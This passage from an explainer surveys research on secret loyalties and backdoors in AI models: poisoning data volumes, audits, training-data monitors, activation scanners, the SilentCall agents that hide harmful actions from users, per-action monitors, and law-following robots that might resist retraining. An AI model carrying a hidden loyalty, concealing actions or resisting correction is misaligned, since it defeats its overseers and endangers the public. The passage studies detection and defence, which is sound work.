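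Training a secret loyalty into a model seems to take far more data than training in a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, and otherwise it behaved normally. After training on about 60,000 conversations, the models showed the loyalty in roughly 70% of the conversations where they were supposed to. A simple backdoor in the same kind of model worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty was still far narrower than the one Forethought fears, so the figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to how hard it would be to corrupt a police robot's loyalty.

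A leading model already in public use has shown a much milder form of favouritism. It systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a machine-learning conference.

### Can inspectors find a hidden loyalty?

Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting their models to reveal the loyalty in conversation. None worked for auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured, even when they knew what kind of conversation would bring out the loyalty. Auditors who knew the name did better, but no method succeeded more than 17% of the time. An automated auditing program also had little success.

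Reading the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated each conversation in random samples of 100 for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven it rated most suspicious were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three most suspicious was, which would be enough to start an investigation. A ruler could check the training data of robots it had trained, but perhaps not of robots it had inherited. The monitor might also miss more carefully disguised data.

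Inspectors can also look for the cue that sets off a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on so few. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results can't show that the biggest models are safe. Other researchers looked at models' internal activity instead, and could tell almost perfectly when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave.

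*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding phrases similar to a backdoor's cue without having to trigger the backdoor. For one model, the method's top results were very similar to the real cue, although none triggered the backdoor. Such phrases could give an inspector a useful lead.

Robots act as well as talk, so a ruler could also check what they do. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that carried out a hidden harmful action alongside their assigned task. On the right cue, the agents did this at least 99.6% of the time and never mentioned it to the user. Implanting this behaviour took more data than the gibberish had, since none of the 161 training runs succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Standard tests of ability and safety didn't reveal the behaviour, but a monitor that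 checked each action before it happened caught every case, while wrongly flagging 1.73% of harmless actions.

At that rate, 1,000 robots each taking 500 actions a day would produce about 8,650 false alarms a day. A ruler could easily afford the eighteen people needed to review them at a minute each. But Pallakonda and colleagues used only one harmful action, so the monitor might do worse against a loyalty that led to many kinds of harmful action. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that monitoring can restrict a disloyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, but that someone with access to the training process could corrupt the monitor.

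The LessWrong post is fairly optimistic about detecting secret loyalties because each has a beneficiary, and inspectors can list the likely ones. It suggests about 25 high-priority names, plus perhaps 500 to 2,000 company insiders. Lamerton and Roger are less hopeful because inspectors would have to test each name under many possible conditions. With 100 conditions and 20 test conversations for each combination, 25 names would require 50,000 conversations and 2,000 names would require four million. That would be too expensive for most researchers, but a ruler with vast AI labour could probably manage it.

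The results might still be hard to interpret. Even when the automated auditor had both the name and the condition, Lamerton and Roger's three main models showed the loyalty in only 40% to 50% of conversations, and ordinary models sometimes gave similar answers.

### Machines that obey the law

Developers could openly build machines that refuse illegal orders, rather than give them a hidden loyalty. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that no such agent should be given government power until people have verified that it will obey the law even when told not to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the framework's central innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

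*Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier essay, defines a law-following AI as one that follows laws as if they applied to it in the same way as to a human. A robot ordered to shoot peaceful protesters would therefore refuse if a human who did so would be breaking the law. This would restore the check that soldiers have traditionally provided. The check might be stronger with robots, because a ruler couldn't threaten their families and no robot would have to wait and see what the others did.

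**Retraining.** A ruler who controls the robots' training can try to remove the refusal, or replace the robots with more obedient ones. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, though it thinks some, such as government oversight, are beyond what any leader could remove alone. But retraining takes time. In Madagascar, the president reportedly fled a day after an army unit turned against him, so robots that refused orders for even a week might bring down a ruler already in trouble. A ruler securely in power, though, could test for refusals and remove them before the next crisis.

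**Changing the law.** A ruler could also make the shooting legal. Robots that follow whatever law is in force would then shoot, while a human soldier might still refuse on moral grounds. During a coup the law may be unclear, because a court and a president may each claim authority. Forethought points out that AI systems usually know less about their circumstances than people do, which makes them easier to deceive, for instance with false reports of recent events. A robot in the square can see whether the protesters are armed, but it may have no way to check whether parliament really approved a state of emergency.

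O'Keefe and colleagues call their account a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on some of these questions, according to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which doesn't try to present a consensus.

A robot that can refuse illegal orders can also refuse legal ones. If one order in 10,000 is illegal, and the robot refuses all the illegal orders but also 1% of the legal ones, it will wrongly refuse about 100 orders for every one it rightly refuses. Even a democratic government would find that hard to accept in a police force.

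Robots whose refusal could survive a dictator's retraining would be even more dangerous. They would have to resist being changed by the people in charge of them, so nobody could correct them if their values were wrong. The LessWrong post leaves open whether developers could train an AI to resist only attempts to give it a secret loyalty.

A robot would be safer if it refused illegal orders but still let people switch it off and retrain it, like a soldier who puts down his rifle and accepts arrest. Such robots would never fight for the resisters, and a ruler could eventually replace them. They would mainly protect a country during an attempted takeover, when a delay of a few days may be enough.

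### Outnumbering every other AI

A ruler with nearly all the computing power could run far more AI than any opponent, keep the best models from others and use them to monitor everyone else's. Forethought gives some reasons to expect such dominance. The cost of developing leading models keeps rising, and AI that does AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that the first four months of fully automated research would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. The leader might then sabotage its rivals or even plant secret loyalties in their models.

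But Forethought also notes that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has been falling about threefold a year. After four years, a rival could match today's best AI with about an eightieth of the computing power. The ruler's AI would also have improved by then, so the rival would benefit most on tasks that don't get harder as that AI improves, such as planning a campaign or translating messages. Breaking into a network would get harder if the ruler's AI became better at finding and repairing flaws.

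A dominant ruler could probably suppress most rival AI at home, because it would control the chips and the electricity. It would have less power over AI in other countries, unless it also dominated those countries.

However, having many AI watchers does not protect a ruler against a secret loyalty. If the ruler uses 100 million copies of one model to watch its robots, and that model is secretly loyal to someone else, every copy is disloyal and would vote the same way.

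Dominance could make a secret loyalty harder to find. The LessWrong post argues that models from different companies can check each other's work, because one plotter is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. This stops working if one company pulls far ahead, which the post describes as more likely than not. A ruler who shut down every independent developer would create the same problem. The ruler could still use trusted older models to check new ones, but the older models would be less capable.
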